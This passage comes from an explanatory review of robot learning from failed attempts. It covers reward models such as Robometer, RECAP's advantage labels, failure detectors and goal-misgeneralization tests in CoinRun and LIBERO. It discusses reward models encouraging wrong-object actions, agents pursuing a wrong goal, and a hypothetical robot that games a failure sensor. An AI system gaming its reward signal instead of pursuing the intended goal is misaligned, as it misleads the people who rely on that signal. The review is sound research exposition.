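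Designers can use the formula to predict, before training, whether a reward model will encourage a mistake. They run the initial policy once, label the outcomes and check whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they compete with. In a task with two cubes, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would encourage the mistake in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they fell from 18% to zero. The prediction was correct in all nine studies where they applied the check, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

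The check uses the robot's own failures, but a person or a simulator has to label which ones involved the wrong object. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Training with this reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.9, and on the physical arm the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. The method requires a simulator during training, and it wouldn't help with a mistake that involves only the named object, such as setting a mug down upside down.

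### Does training on failures make a better judge?

Reward models are trained mostly on successes, so adding failures seems an obvious improvement, but a failed attempt is hard to grade frame by frame. Robometer avoids such grading by learning from comparisons, where the model only has to learn that a success is better than a failure at the same task.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured what this adds. They checked how well each model's scores matched the true order of failed, partial and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

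| What the reward model trained on | Simulated tasks | Real robots in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress within successful attempts | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus comparisons without real failures | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Failures clearly helped in both settings, although comparisons helped more on real robots. In simulation, policies also learned faster with the reward model trained on failures.

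Lee and colleagues trained a model on ordinary successes and on natural failures that all came from one type of robot. Its average error across the benchmark was 1.45 grades. Adding artificial failures reduced the error to 0.85. Some of these were successful videos cut short, and others were successful videos paired with a new instruction that the robot had not carried out, which is hindsight relabeling in reverse. On the robot that had supplied the natural failures, the artificial ones made almost no difference (0.80 without them and 0.81 with them). Part of the overall gain may come from the benchmark, since many of its failures were made in the same way as the artificial ones used in training.

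Failures may mainly teach a model to judge the kind of robot they came from. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on 52,598 attempts, including many failures. The model's balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2% on a familiar type of robot, but fell from 79.4% to 78.2% on attempts from laboratories not in the fine-tuning data. *FailBench* also found, on a wider range of robots, that models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the models they were built from, and worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model.

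A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from artificial failures. Robometer and several other models train on successful videos played backward, to represent lost progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own benchmark, points out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forward in time. Luo and colleagues recommend more specific failures, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

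### What the best judges still miss

For their benchmark, Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, so the policies themselves produced the failures. They tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini.

The best models were good at judging finished attempts. Among several attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models scored the most complete one highest at least three-quarters of the time. Random choice would pick it less than half the time. This ability is useful for deciding which recordings to keep.

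The models were much worse at detecting when a task went backward. Given the whole video, GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance of hits and false alarms, but it detected only 24% of the setbacks. When it compared two images at a time, it detected 36%, and about two-thirds of the setbacks it reported were false alarms. General-purpose models detected dropped objects relatively easily but had more trouble with objects put in the wrong place, because the grasp, the movement and the release all look like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

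A common test of reward models misses this weakness because it measures whether scores rise over the course of a successful video. A score that rises steadily with time, whatever the video shows, gets a perfect 1.0. In Robometer's tests on real robots, including failures in the training greatly improved the ranking of attempts, but this measure stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 with or without them.

How often a reward model mistakes failure for success depends heavily on the model and the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues looked at failures in which the robot made the expected movements without effect or broke part of the instruction. Three of the models each scored half or more of these failures at least as high as a typical success, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer did so for only a few. Robometer did well here but poorly with the drawers, which suggests that a model with a low average false-positive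 rate can still be prone to a particular mistake. On the assembly tasks in *FailBench* that depend on contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Stricter thresholds remove some false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no, and therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This works when the model is less sure of its false positives than of real successes. A stricter threshold would not have fixed the drawer task, where Robometer's success test accepted wrong drawers more often than right ones.

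Sometimes the video doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded. When Chen had a person label 200 videos shared by robot hobbyists and researchers, the outcome of 65 was unclear. In the benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues, more than a third of the single camera views did not show enough to judge the task fully. None of the 27 models had a way to report this, and most of the models that compared pairs of images still reported progress when the view showed nothing of the task. Adding cameras improved the judgments of all five models that could take each view as a separate input. A second camera would probably also have shown that the simulated hand only appeared to grasp.

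## How do large robot models use their own failed attempts?

When a video doesn't clearly show whether a robot succeeded, designers can have people judge the attempt instead. Some of the best-known work on large robot models relies on these judgments and trains the models on both their failures and their successes.

These models are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA starts from a vision-language model that has learned from images and text on the web. Designers add a part that produces motor commands and train the network on recorded robot attempts. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", then generates a short sequence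 of motor commands by refining random numbers in several steps.

### Why copying successes isn't enough

Designers usually train VLAs to copy successful demonstrations, which rarely show how to recover from a mistake. If the robot knocks the mug sideways, its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the errors build up.

Suppose a task takes 100 short sequences of commands, each with a 1% chance of a mistake. A robot that never recovers from a mistake will succeed about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it recovers from half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 61%, and if it recovers from nine in ten, the rate rises to 90%.

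Extra time doesn't help robots recover from mistakes much. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) doubled the time limit on a set of long simulated tasks. The success rates of three vision-language-action models rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so most of the robots that had gone wrong did not recover.

### Four uses for a failed attempt

Methods that train on failed attempts differ in what they take from them and in what someone has to add:

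| Use of the failure | What the robot can learn | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the value of the actions | What to do less often | A score or a test for success |
| Mark the actions as bad, but still train on them | How better and worse actions differ | A label for each action |
| Learn a recovery | How to continue after a mistake | Examples of actions that work |
| Detect failure during execution | When to stop or retry | Outcome labels and a fallback |

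Some methods combine several of these.

### How RECAP turns a failure into a text label

RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, marks actions as good or bad and keeps training on both. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an operator who can take over. People then rate each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combines the ratings into a single label, success or failure. The label determines the reward:

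$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

C_fail is a large constant, so the robot can't gain by failing quickly to avoid the time penalty. It can't gain by idling either, because each task has a time limit and running out of time counts as a failure.

A separate, smaller network learns the value function. It receives the images and the instruction and predicts the return, which for a likely success is the number of steps left with a minus sign in front. It trains on all the attempts so far, and the failures teach it which situations tend to end badly. The *advantage* then compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function had predicted:

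$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

During training on a specific task, N is 50. Suppose the value function predicts that putting the mug on the coaster will take another 200 steps. If it predicts 120 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the mug has slipped and the predicted return has dropped to −600, the advantage is −50 − 600 + 200 = −450.

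A failed attempt can therefore contain good actions. If the arm reaches for the mug efficiently and drops it later, the reach can have a positive advantage even though the attempt fails.

RECAP adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the VLA's input if an action's advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The VLA learns to copy every recorded action, with that action's label in the input. When the robot works on its own, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

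A "positive" label means that an action did better than most of what the robot has recently done at that task, not that it was correct. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest attempts counts as positive, so some actions would get the label even if every one of those attempts had failed.

Actions by a human operator are an exception, because RECAP marks them as positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is reasonable if operators always make good corrections. They also point out that taking over is disruptive, and that corrections vary in quality and do little for subtle qualities such as speed. If an operator rescued a slipping mug but set it down beside the coaster, RECAP would train the robot on the whole movement as a good example.

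### What do the bad actions contribute?

A model that has learned the labels perfectly chooses its actions according to Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive}) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\,P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)$$

Suppose the robot grasps the mug by the handle half the time and by the rim half the time. The label is positive for 80% of the handle grasps and 20% of the rim grasps. With "Advantage: positive" in its input, the robot will choose the handle 80% of the time.

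But a robot that copied only the positive actions would also choose the handle 80% of the time. So with unlimited data and a perfect fit, training on the actions marked as bad would add nothing at this stage. The failures would still matter, because the value function needs them to label the actions correctly. With limited data, training on the bad actions may also help the network learn how movements depend on what it observes.

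The bad actions also let designers exaggerate the contrast, using

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting β = 1 gives the same policy as before, while β = 2 makes the robot choose the handle 94% of the time. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β can make motions too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold and used β = 1 by default.

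The labels also don't remove luck completely. If a tossed mug happens to land on the coaster within the 50 steps, the toss still gets a positive label, much as it would in cloning. The advantage does average out luck after those steps, because the value function predicts the usual outcome from there.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. The main baseline was the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, training on the robot's attempts and the operators' corrections more than doubled *throughput*, the number of successes per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

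Throughput depends on speed as well as success, and the reward penalizes every step, so part of the gain comes from working faster. This is clearest in a simpler laundry task with T-shirts and shorts, where the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without any corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the folding faster. Overall, throughput rose by 50%. The threshold for counting data as positive was much stricter on this task, and only about 10% of the data met it.

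Box assembly took longer to improve. In each round, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

These results are strong evidence that practice helps a large VLA, but they don't isolate what the failures contributed. For espresso, the new data consisted of 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 with corrections. Amin and colleagues don't report training RECAP on the same data without the failures.

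The closest thing to such a test is a comparison with advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions and gives bad ones little weight. On the simpler laundry task, this method reached a reasonable success rate with the same data, but its policy was much slower than RECAP's, which supports keeping the bad actions. But the weighted version started from a model that had never trained with advantage labels, which may explain some of the difference.

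Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FailPatch* that two systems from the same year, SOP and Learning while Deploying, extend training during deployment to fleets of physical robots.

### A shirt with its collar up

One RECAP experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt within 200 seconds, with the collar centered and facing up. The shirt always started flat on the table, in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

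In the main text, Amin and colleagues write that this took no corrections or additional demonstrations. But for the same test, their appendix lists about 1,000 attempts by the robot alone and 658 with corrections. They may have collected the corrections without using them in the final training, but they don't explain the discrepancy. It is therefore uncertain whether the robot's own attempts were enough.

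The labels may have taught the robot something about what people wanted. The policy trained on demonstrations often broke the rule about the collar, and the robot's movements could not have revealed that rule. People applied it when they judged the attempts, and their judgments changed how the robot folded the shirt.

The robot may have learned to aim for an upward-facing collar, or it may have learned a sequence of folds that leaves the collar facing up from this particular starting position. Either would lead to 97% success with the same shirt in the same place every time, so the result doesn't show which one it learned.

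To test whether the robot learned the goal or just the sequence of folds, someone could lay the shirt face down or turn it around. A robot that had learned the goal would change its folds to bring the collar up, while one that had learned the sequence would repeat the old folds and might leave the collar underneath. Trying a different shirt would also help, because the robot might be relying on the original shirt's orange color or on how its fabric bends. Until someone runs such tests, the safest description is that RECAP removed a mistake.

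### When success labels make the robot worse

Adding an outcome label to a VLA's input does not reliably help. Yu and colleagues tried it on four long simulated tasks, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task from the robot's own policy. They added "success: True" or "success: False" to the instruction during training and always requested success at test time. The average success rate fell from 49.5% to 40.75%.

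One likely reason is that a single label for a whole failed attempt also marks the good actions at its start as bad. When Yu and colleagues labeled each short sequence of actions separately, the success rate recovered to 46.0%, still below its starting value.

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop when the failures came from human operators. A VLA that took the reward as an input and trained on both successes and failures inserted plugs correctly 30.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the same VLA trained only on successes. On a drawer-packing task, the figures were 50.8% and 67.5%. The earlier *LEAF* experiments, which also wrote the outcome into the instruction, found only limited learning from failure.

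RECAP may do better because its labels measure progress against a prediction, or because the model had already seen these labels during pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. RECAP also had several times as many attempts per task. No experiment separates these explanations, so RECAP's success is not good evidence that labeled failures will help a smaller project.

### Steering away from failed actions

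In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) keep successes and failures apart. They run a VLA, collect its failed attempts and use them to train a second action generator, which learns to produce the kinds of action that fail. The original generator learns only from successes. As the robot refines random numbers into an action, each refinement combines the two generators' outputs:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{success}} - \alpha\,(1 - \cos\theta)\,\epsilon_{\text{failure}}$$

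Here θ is the angle between the generators' outputs, and α sets the overall strength. If the outputs point in the same direction, cos θ is 1 and the failure generator has no influence. This is useful early on, when successful and failed attempts both reach for the mug. If the outputs are at right angles, the failure generator has a weight of α, and if they are opposite, its weight is 2α.

Zheng and colleagues also used a motion planner to repair some of the failed attempts, and trained the success generator on the repaired versions. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate and then a spoon in the bowl. The success rates over 150 attempts separate the two effects:

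| | Without repaired attempts | With repaired attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success generator only | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| With the failure generator | 50.7% | 56.7% |

The robot's raw failures helped even when nobody supplied a better action. When a physical arm had to pick up a yellow cube, turning on the failure generator raised its success rate from 50% to 92% over 50 trials. Both figures come from the same trained model, so extra training can't explain the difference.

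Steering away from failure works only because the other generator, trained on successes, steers toward the goal. Too much steering also lowers the success rate. In another two-step task, it fell from 71.3% with α at 1 to 66.0% with α at 5.

Repaired attempts helped more when the scene changed. The researchers asked the robot to put a lemon and a strawberry, neither of which it had trained on, into a bowl on a cluttered table. The VLA trained only on successes succeeded 10.7% of the time. Adding repaired attempts raised the rate to 54.7%, and also adding the failure generator raised it to 64.0%.

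### Where does an attempt break down?

A failure is more useful if the robot knows which part of the attempt went wrong. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) lets a VLA practice in a simulated copy of its workspace. The simulator divides each attempt into phases, such as grasping the block and placing it on the coaster, and gives the robot a score between 0 and 1 for how far it got.

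In a failed attempt, the phase where the robot got stuck receives a reward of 0, and each completed phase receives a reward equal to the fraction of the task the robot finished. Training turns each reward r into a label y = 2r − 1, then makes actions with positive labels more likely and actions with negative labels less likely. If the robot gets 70% of the way through the task, the completed phases have a label of +0.4 and the phase where it got stuck has −1. If it gets only 30% of the way, even the completed phases have a label of −0.4, so this method can also discourage good early actions.

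The labels usually identified the phase where recovery became impossible. Chen and colleagues tested this on 192 failed attempts by resetting the simulator to different moments and checking whether the policy could still recover. The phase with the lowest label was the correct one in 78.1% of cases, compared with 46.4% for a score based on the distance to the goal.

They then tested the policies on a physical arm, which had to place a block on a coaster, sweep a cube into a dustpan and plug in a connector. Each figure covers 90 trials:

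| Training | Familiar conditions | New lighting, background and positions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, real and simulated | 56.7% | 41.1% |
| The same, then PPO with success or failure as the reward | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| The same, then phase labels | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Practice in simulation clearly helped. The advantage over PPO is much less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (62.2% to 80.4% against 57.6% to 76.5% in the new conditions).

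This robot learned from its own failures, but its designers set the goal. They wrote the tests for every phase by hand, including the one that checks whether the block is on the coaster. The failures showed how far the robot could get toward a goal that the simulator could already detect.

Park and colleagues use failures to lower the value of whole plans. Their system proposes sequences of subgoals and estimates the probability that each sequence will reach success before failure. It then passes the best plan to a controller trained only on successes. If a bowl blocks the drawer, for example, the planner can choose a plan that moves the bowl first. The full system succeeded at 61.1% of plug insertions and 75.2% of drawer tasks in simulation. A version that searched for plans the same way but had no failure data succeeded at 50.0% and 66.3%. That version ranked plans by the model's confidence,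 so the gain may partly come from the explicit estimate of success.

### Learning to recover

To recover from a mistake, a robot needs to know when to change course and what to do instead. FailPatch, a method from Yu and colleagues, learns the first from the robot's own failures and the second from demonstrations. It leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a small network that can adjust the VLA's internal state just before the VLA produces an action.

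A vision-language model first marks where each failure began in the recorded attempts. FailPatch learns to leave the VLA's internal state unchanged until that point, then shift it toward the states that occurred at similar moments in successful attempts. It also trains on demonstrations, which keep its adjustments close to actions that a robot can carry out, but it doesn't need anyone to demonstrate how to correct each failure.

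On the four simulated tasks where outcome labels had hurt performance, FailPatch raised success from 49.5% to 60.5%. The same added network trained only on demonstrations reached 49.25%, so the extra capacity alone did not help. PPO reached 55.75% after far more practice. On a physical two-armed robot, FailPatch raised success from 41.1% to 57.8% over 90 trials.

The comparison with outcome labels suggests that how a method uses failures can matter more than whether it uses them. Both methods used the same recorded attempts, but the robot got worse when it had to copy failed actions labeled with their outcome, and better when the failures only determined when to intervene.

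In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) generate both the failures and the recoveries. They take a working motion plan in simulation and shift or rotate one of its poses, or freeze the arm for a while. If the task fails, they look for a movement back toward the correct path, replay the attempt with that movement included, and keep the recovery only if the attempt succeeds. They use the resulting 131,000 examples to train a separate vision-language model, which watches the robot and suggests corrections. This model raised the average performance of vision-language-action models on simulated tasks by up to 22.6%.

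These examples teach recovery from movement errors, since every failure starts with a misplaced or motionless arm. None of them shows the robot moving skillfully toward the wrong object. A robot's own failures would include such mistakes if its policy tends to make them.

### Noticing a failure in time

A robot can also benefit from its failures without learning any new actions. In the system by Landeg and Tambe, a small network reads the VLA's internal state and estimates the probability that the current attempt will fail. It trains on thousands of the VLA's attempts, labeled only by outcome. When the probability crosses a threshold, the arm reverses its recent movements, and the unchanged VLA tries again.

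On the long simulated tasks, the system raised the success rates of three VLAs from 61.0% to 68.4%, from 85.3% to 92.4% and from 94.7% to 96.3%. Each VLA had the same time limit with and without the system, and time spent retreating counted toward it.

False alarms limit what such a system can achieve. Suppose it rescues a fraction c of the attempts that would have failed and spoils a fraction b of those that would have succeeded. If F and S are the original failure and success rates, the success rate changes by

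$$cF - bS$$

The best of the three VLAs had 124 successes for every failure on one set of easy tasks. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would lower the success rate more than rescuing every failure would raise it. On the long tasks, one setting with a low threshold and long retreats lowered the same VLA's success rate by 1.9 points.

The detector learned only to predict the failure label, so on its own it would only avoid failures. It helps because the VLA it interrupts can already pursue the goal and often succeeds on a second try. Retracing the arm's path doesn't undo changes to the objects, so a mug that has fallen over will still be lying there.

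### What changed between training and testing?

Most of these experiments tested the robot under some new conditions, but they varied the scene much more than the goal:

| Experiment | Whose failures | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, collar test | The robot's own | Nothing, by design |
| Yu and colleagues | The robot's own | Randomized scenes, in some simulated tests |
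| Zheng and colleagues | The robot's own | New objects and clutter, in some simulated tests |
| Chen and colleagues | The robot's own, in simulation | Lighting, background and positions |
| Park and colleagues | Human operators' | New colors, shapes and placements |

The task with the lemon and strawberry comes closest to a new goal, because the instruction named objects that the robot had not trained on. But the robot still had to put objects into a container, and no outcome that had counted as a failure in training became the right one. That would happen with the folded shirt if the instruction asked for the collar to face down.

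## Does the behavior change when the goal changes?

If someone asked the laundry robot for a collar that faces down, it would change its folds if it had learned to fold shirts as instructed, but would leave the collar facing up if it had only learned to avoid the old failure. It would succeed at the original task either way, so we can't use that success to determine which it learned.

A test can show whether the behavior depends on what people want or on what triggers the failure signal by keeping the scene the same and changing only one of the two.

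### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a robot puts the mug on the coaster every time. It may have learned to put whatever the instruction names on the coaster, to keep the floor sensor quiet, or to repeat one movement that ends where the coaster has always been. These explanations make different predictions:

| Change | It learned the goal | It learned to avoid the failure signal | It learned one movement |
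|---|---|---|---|
| The coaster moves 20 cm to the left | Mug on the coaster | Mug anywhere but the floor | Mug at the old spot |
| "Put the bowl on the coaster" | Bowl on the coaster | Any result that keeps the mug off the floor | Mug on the coaster |
| The sensor is off | No change | Less care with the mug | No change |
| The sensor now reports a failure when the mug touches the coaster | Mug stays on the coaster | Robot lifts the mug off again | No change |

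The last two rows apply only if the robot can observe the sensor while it works. But they distinguish failure avoidance from a memorized movement, which moving the coaster can't fully do.

A robot can also pass by luck. If a policy that ignores the coaster would hit it in half of the trials, a success rate of 55% is little evidence that the robot takes the coaster into account.

### Running past the coin

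The best-known version of this test comes from video games. Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward. The reward is correct, unlike in reward misidentification.

In the researchers' main experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. The agent had always found the coin at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it, though it still got past enemies and obstacles competently.

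Some coins lie directly in the agent's path, so it collects them by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had partly learned the goal. An agent with a modified training method reached 71.70%.

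Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

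The researchers also examined the agent's value function in CoinRun. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. Yet when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it every time it got there (114 out of 114), leaving the area with the highest estimated value. The policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals, so inspecting a robot's value function does not reliably predict what its policy will do.

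### When does a failure count against the wrong goal?

When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin much more often, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. The maze needed more variety in training, since the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

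In the original levels, an agent that dies in the lava has reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, so its failure gives no information about which goal people meant. Once the coin can lie in the middle, an agent can reach the end and earn nothing, which is evidence against "run to the end". For a robot, this suggests that the number of failures matters less than whether some of them come from successfully pursuing the wrong goal.

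### New requests for robot arms

Most changed-goal tests of VLAs build on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by barely visible shifts in where the objects start. A robot could therefore score above 90% by repeating memorized movements.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on altered versions of the tasks. Rewording the instruction hurt performance less than most other changes, but that may not mean the models understood language well. When the researchers deleted the instruction, a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before at picking up objects, and got much worse only on the long tasks. When they changed requests such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene,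 success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original item.

A good score on reworded instructions is weak evidence that a robot's behavior depends on the goal. A model evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 83.9% of the language variants in LIBERO-Plus, but those variants keep the intended task (*DIVA*, 2026), so the robot can pass by doing what it has always done.

Zhou and colleagues reported that three models failed almost completely when objects moved or the task changed. In one example, the arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. In another, it made its usual movement even though the instruction was "xxx".

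Some of these results need correcting. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain that the released test code gave the robot the original instruction but judged it by the new one, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed the changed tasks. The same bug might explain why "xxx" had no effect, if that test used the same code.

With the bug fixed, two more recent comparisons are possible. These are average success rates over the four sets of tasks:

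| What changed | Must the robot act differently? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 96% | 93% |
| The wording | No | 96% | 92% |
| The object's appearance | Usually not | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swapped places | Yes | 27% | 1% |
| The requested task | Yes | 26% | 20% |

Both models failed most of the time when the old behavior was no longer correct. They followed some changed requests, though, so the original account of total collapse was overstated.

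### Skillful movements toward the wrong object

A low score could still mean that the new tasks were too hard. To check this, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple controller that read the target from the same instruction and knew where everything was. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts on one set of changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5. The tasks were therefore feasible, and the instruction contained enough information to do them.

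The researchers also classified 381 attempts by π0.5 under various changes. The arm carried out the original task in 52% of them and a different task from its training in another 15%. It did what was asked, or nearly so, in 27%, and showed no recognizable behavior in only 4%. Like the CoinRun agent, the arm mostly kept its skill after the change. The robot wasn't simply ignoring language, since a new instruction sometimes led it to perform a different task it had learned.

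Nine of these attempts closely resemble the mug test. The instruction stayed the same, but the researchers swapped the named object with another and moved that other object 10 cm from the usual pickup spot. All nine times, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. The arm could evidently see and grasp well enough, but it had learned to take whatever was in roughly that place.

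Asking the robot to state the goal does not solve the problem. In *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), a robot has to work out from the instruction which block to pick up. One model wrote out its reasoning before acting. When it grasped a block but failed the task, it had usually identified the right block and then picked up a different one. Its written answer was wrong in only 6.7% of these attempts.

Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to the demonstrations, which usually pair each instruction with a narrow range of movements. An agent can fit such data equally well by memorizing the movement or by understanding the instruction. Using four times as many demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate the failures.

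Varying the scene did help. One experiment trained a physical arm on either 400 demonstrations in one layout or 400 spread over four layouts, where the same instruction required a different reach in each. With the objects in positions absent from both training sets, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and 30 of 40 after training on four. That rose to 35 when each training update also included matching demonstrations from two layouts.

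However, the robot learned to distinguish only what varied in training. In simulation, varying the scene reduced how often the arm used the old destination when the instruction named a new one, from 29 of 30 attempts to 3. The arm still picked up a bowl when the instruction named something else, because every instruction in that part of the training had involved the bowl.

### Does trial and error generalize better than imitation?

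These models learned from demonstrations, so their results don't show whether a robot that practices and fails would do better. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*. They trained OpenVLA to put objects on a plate in simulation, either by imitating 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which more no longer helped, or by practicing with PPO. The practicing version earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

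Because they report grasps of the right object as well as completed tasks, it is possible to look at choosing and finishing separately:

| Test | Right object grasped: imitation | Right object grasped: PPO | Task completed: imitation | Task completed: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 92.2% | 97.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New wording | 88.5% | 96.9% | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| One new object | 81.8% | 87.5% | 45.3% | 71.4% |
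| Two new objects, one of them named | 65.6% | 75.0% | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 57.3% | 89.1% | 28.6% | 74.5% |

PPO did better in every row, and the largest gain came when the object moved during the attempt. The PPO policy had learned to recover from missed grasps, while the imitating policy continued as if the grasp had succeeded. This is probably the best evidence in the comparison that practice, including failed practice, teaches something demonstrations leave out.

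The test with two new objects is the closest to a changed goal. Imitation completed 45% of the attempts in which it had grasped the right object (29.7/65.6), and PPO completed 77%. If PPO had improved only the grasping, overall success would have risen from 29.7% to about 34%. The remaining 24 points of PPO's gain came from completing the task more often after a correct grasp. Adding the second object lowered grasp accuracy by 16 points for imitation and 12.5 for PPO, so PPO seems to have been only slightly better at choosing the right object.

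That isn't surprising, because each training scene contained one object and one plate. The instruction always named the only object, so the robot couldn't learn from a failed attempt that the name mattered. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a robot likewise followed instructions less well after training on scenes with a single object than after training on scenes where only the text specified the task.

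### Practice and new goals

Other studies also found that practice transfers poorly to new goals. *π_RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improves performance on similar tasks but "fails to generalize effectively to novel task objectives". *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested a policy on five tasks in which two objects had swapped places, and the policy scored 0% on all five before and after reinforcement learning. In LIBERO-Plus, the model trained with reinforcement learning, RIPT-VLA, was about as fragile as OpenVLA-OFT.

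Chen and colleagues tested this by training their standard model further with PPO, after imitation, on the original instructions and scenes. Its success rate in training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its success rates with swapped objects and changed tasks stayed within 4 percentage points of their starting values. This was a single training run, and longer practice might do more. Still, the familiar movement was correct in every practice scene, so nothing in the training discouraged it.

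More varied practice seems to work better. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practice on few tasks made a robot worse with unseen objects. With many training tasks, methods that learn a value function raised the overall success rate above the starting policy's by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes with a familiar object, and by up to 39 points when the object was new too. Practicing in more scenes helped most with new scenes, and practicing with more objects helped most with new objects. Some of the gain in overall success could come from better grasping rather than better attention to the instruction.

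Reinforcement learning may also help a robot keep its older skills, for reasons that have little to do with learning from failure. Imitating new demonstrations can erase those skills, and *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model's behavior less. In *VLA-OPD* (2026), imitating recorded demonstrations reduced success on some unseen tasks to nearly zero. Reinforcement learning largely avoided this, but so did a method in which a teacher supervised the policy on its own attempts. Training on the robot's own behavior may therefore have protected the older skills, whether or not anything marked an attempt as failed.

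If so, a practiced robot could do better with a changed instruction simply because it has kept more of what it knew. Designers should therefore run the changed-goal test before practice as well as after.

### What can a changed-goal test settle?

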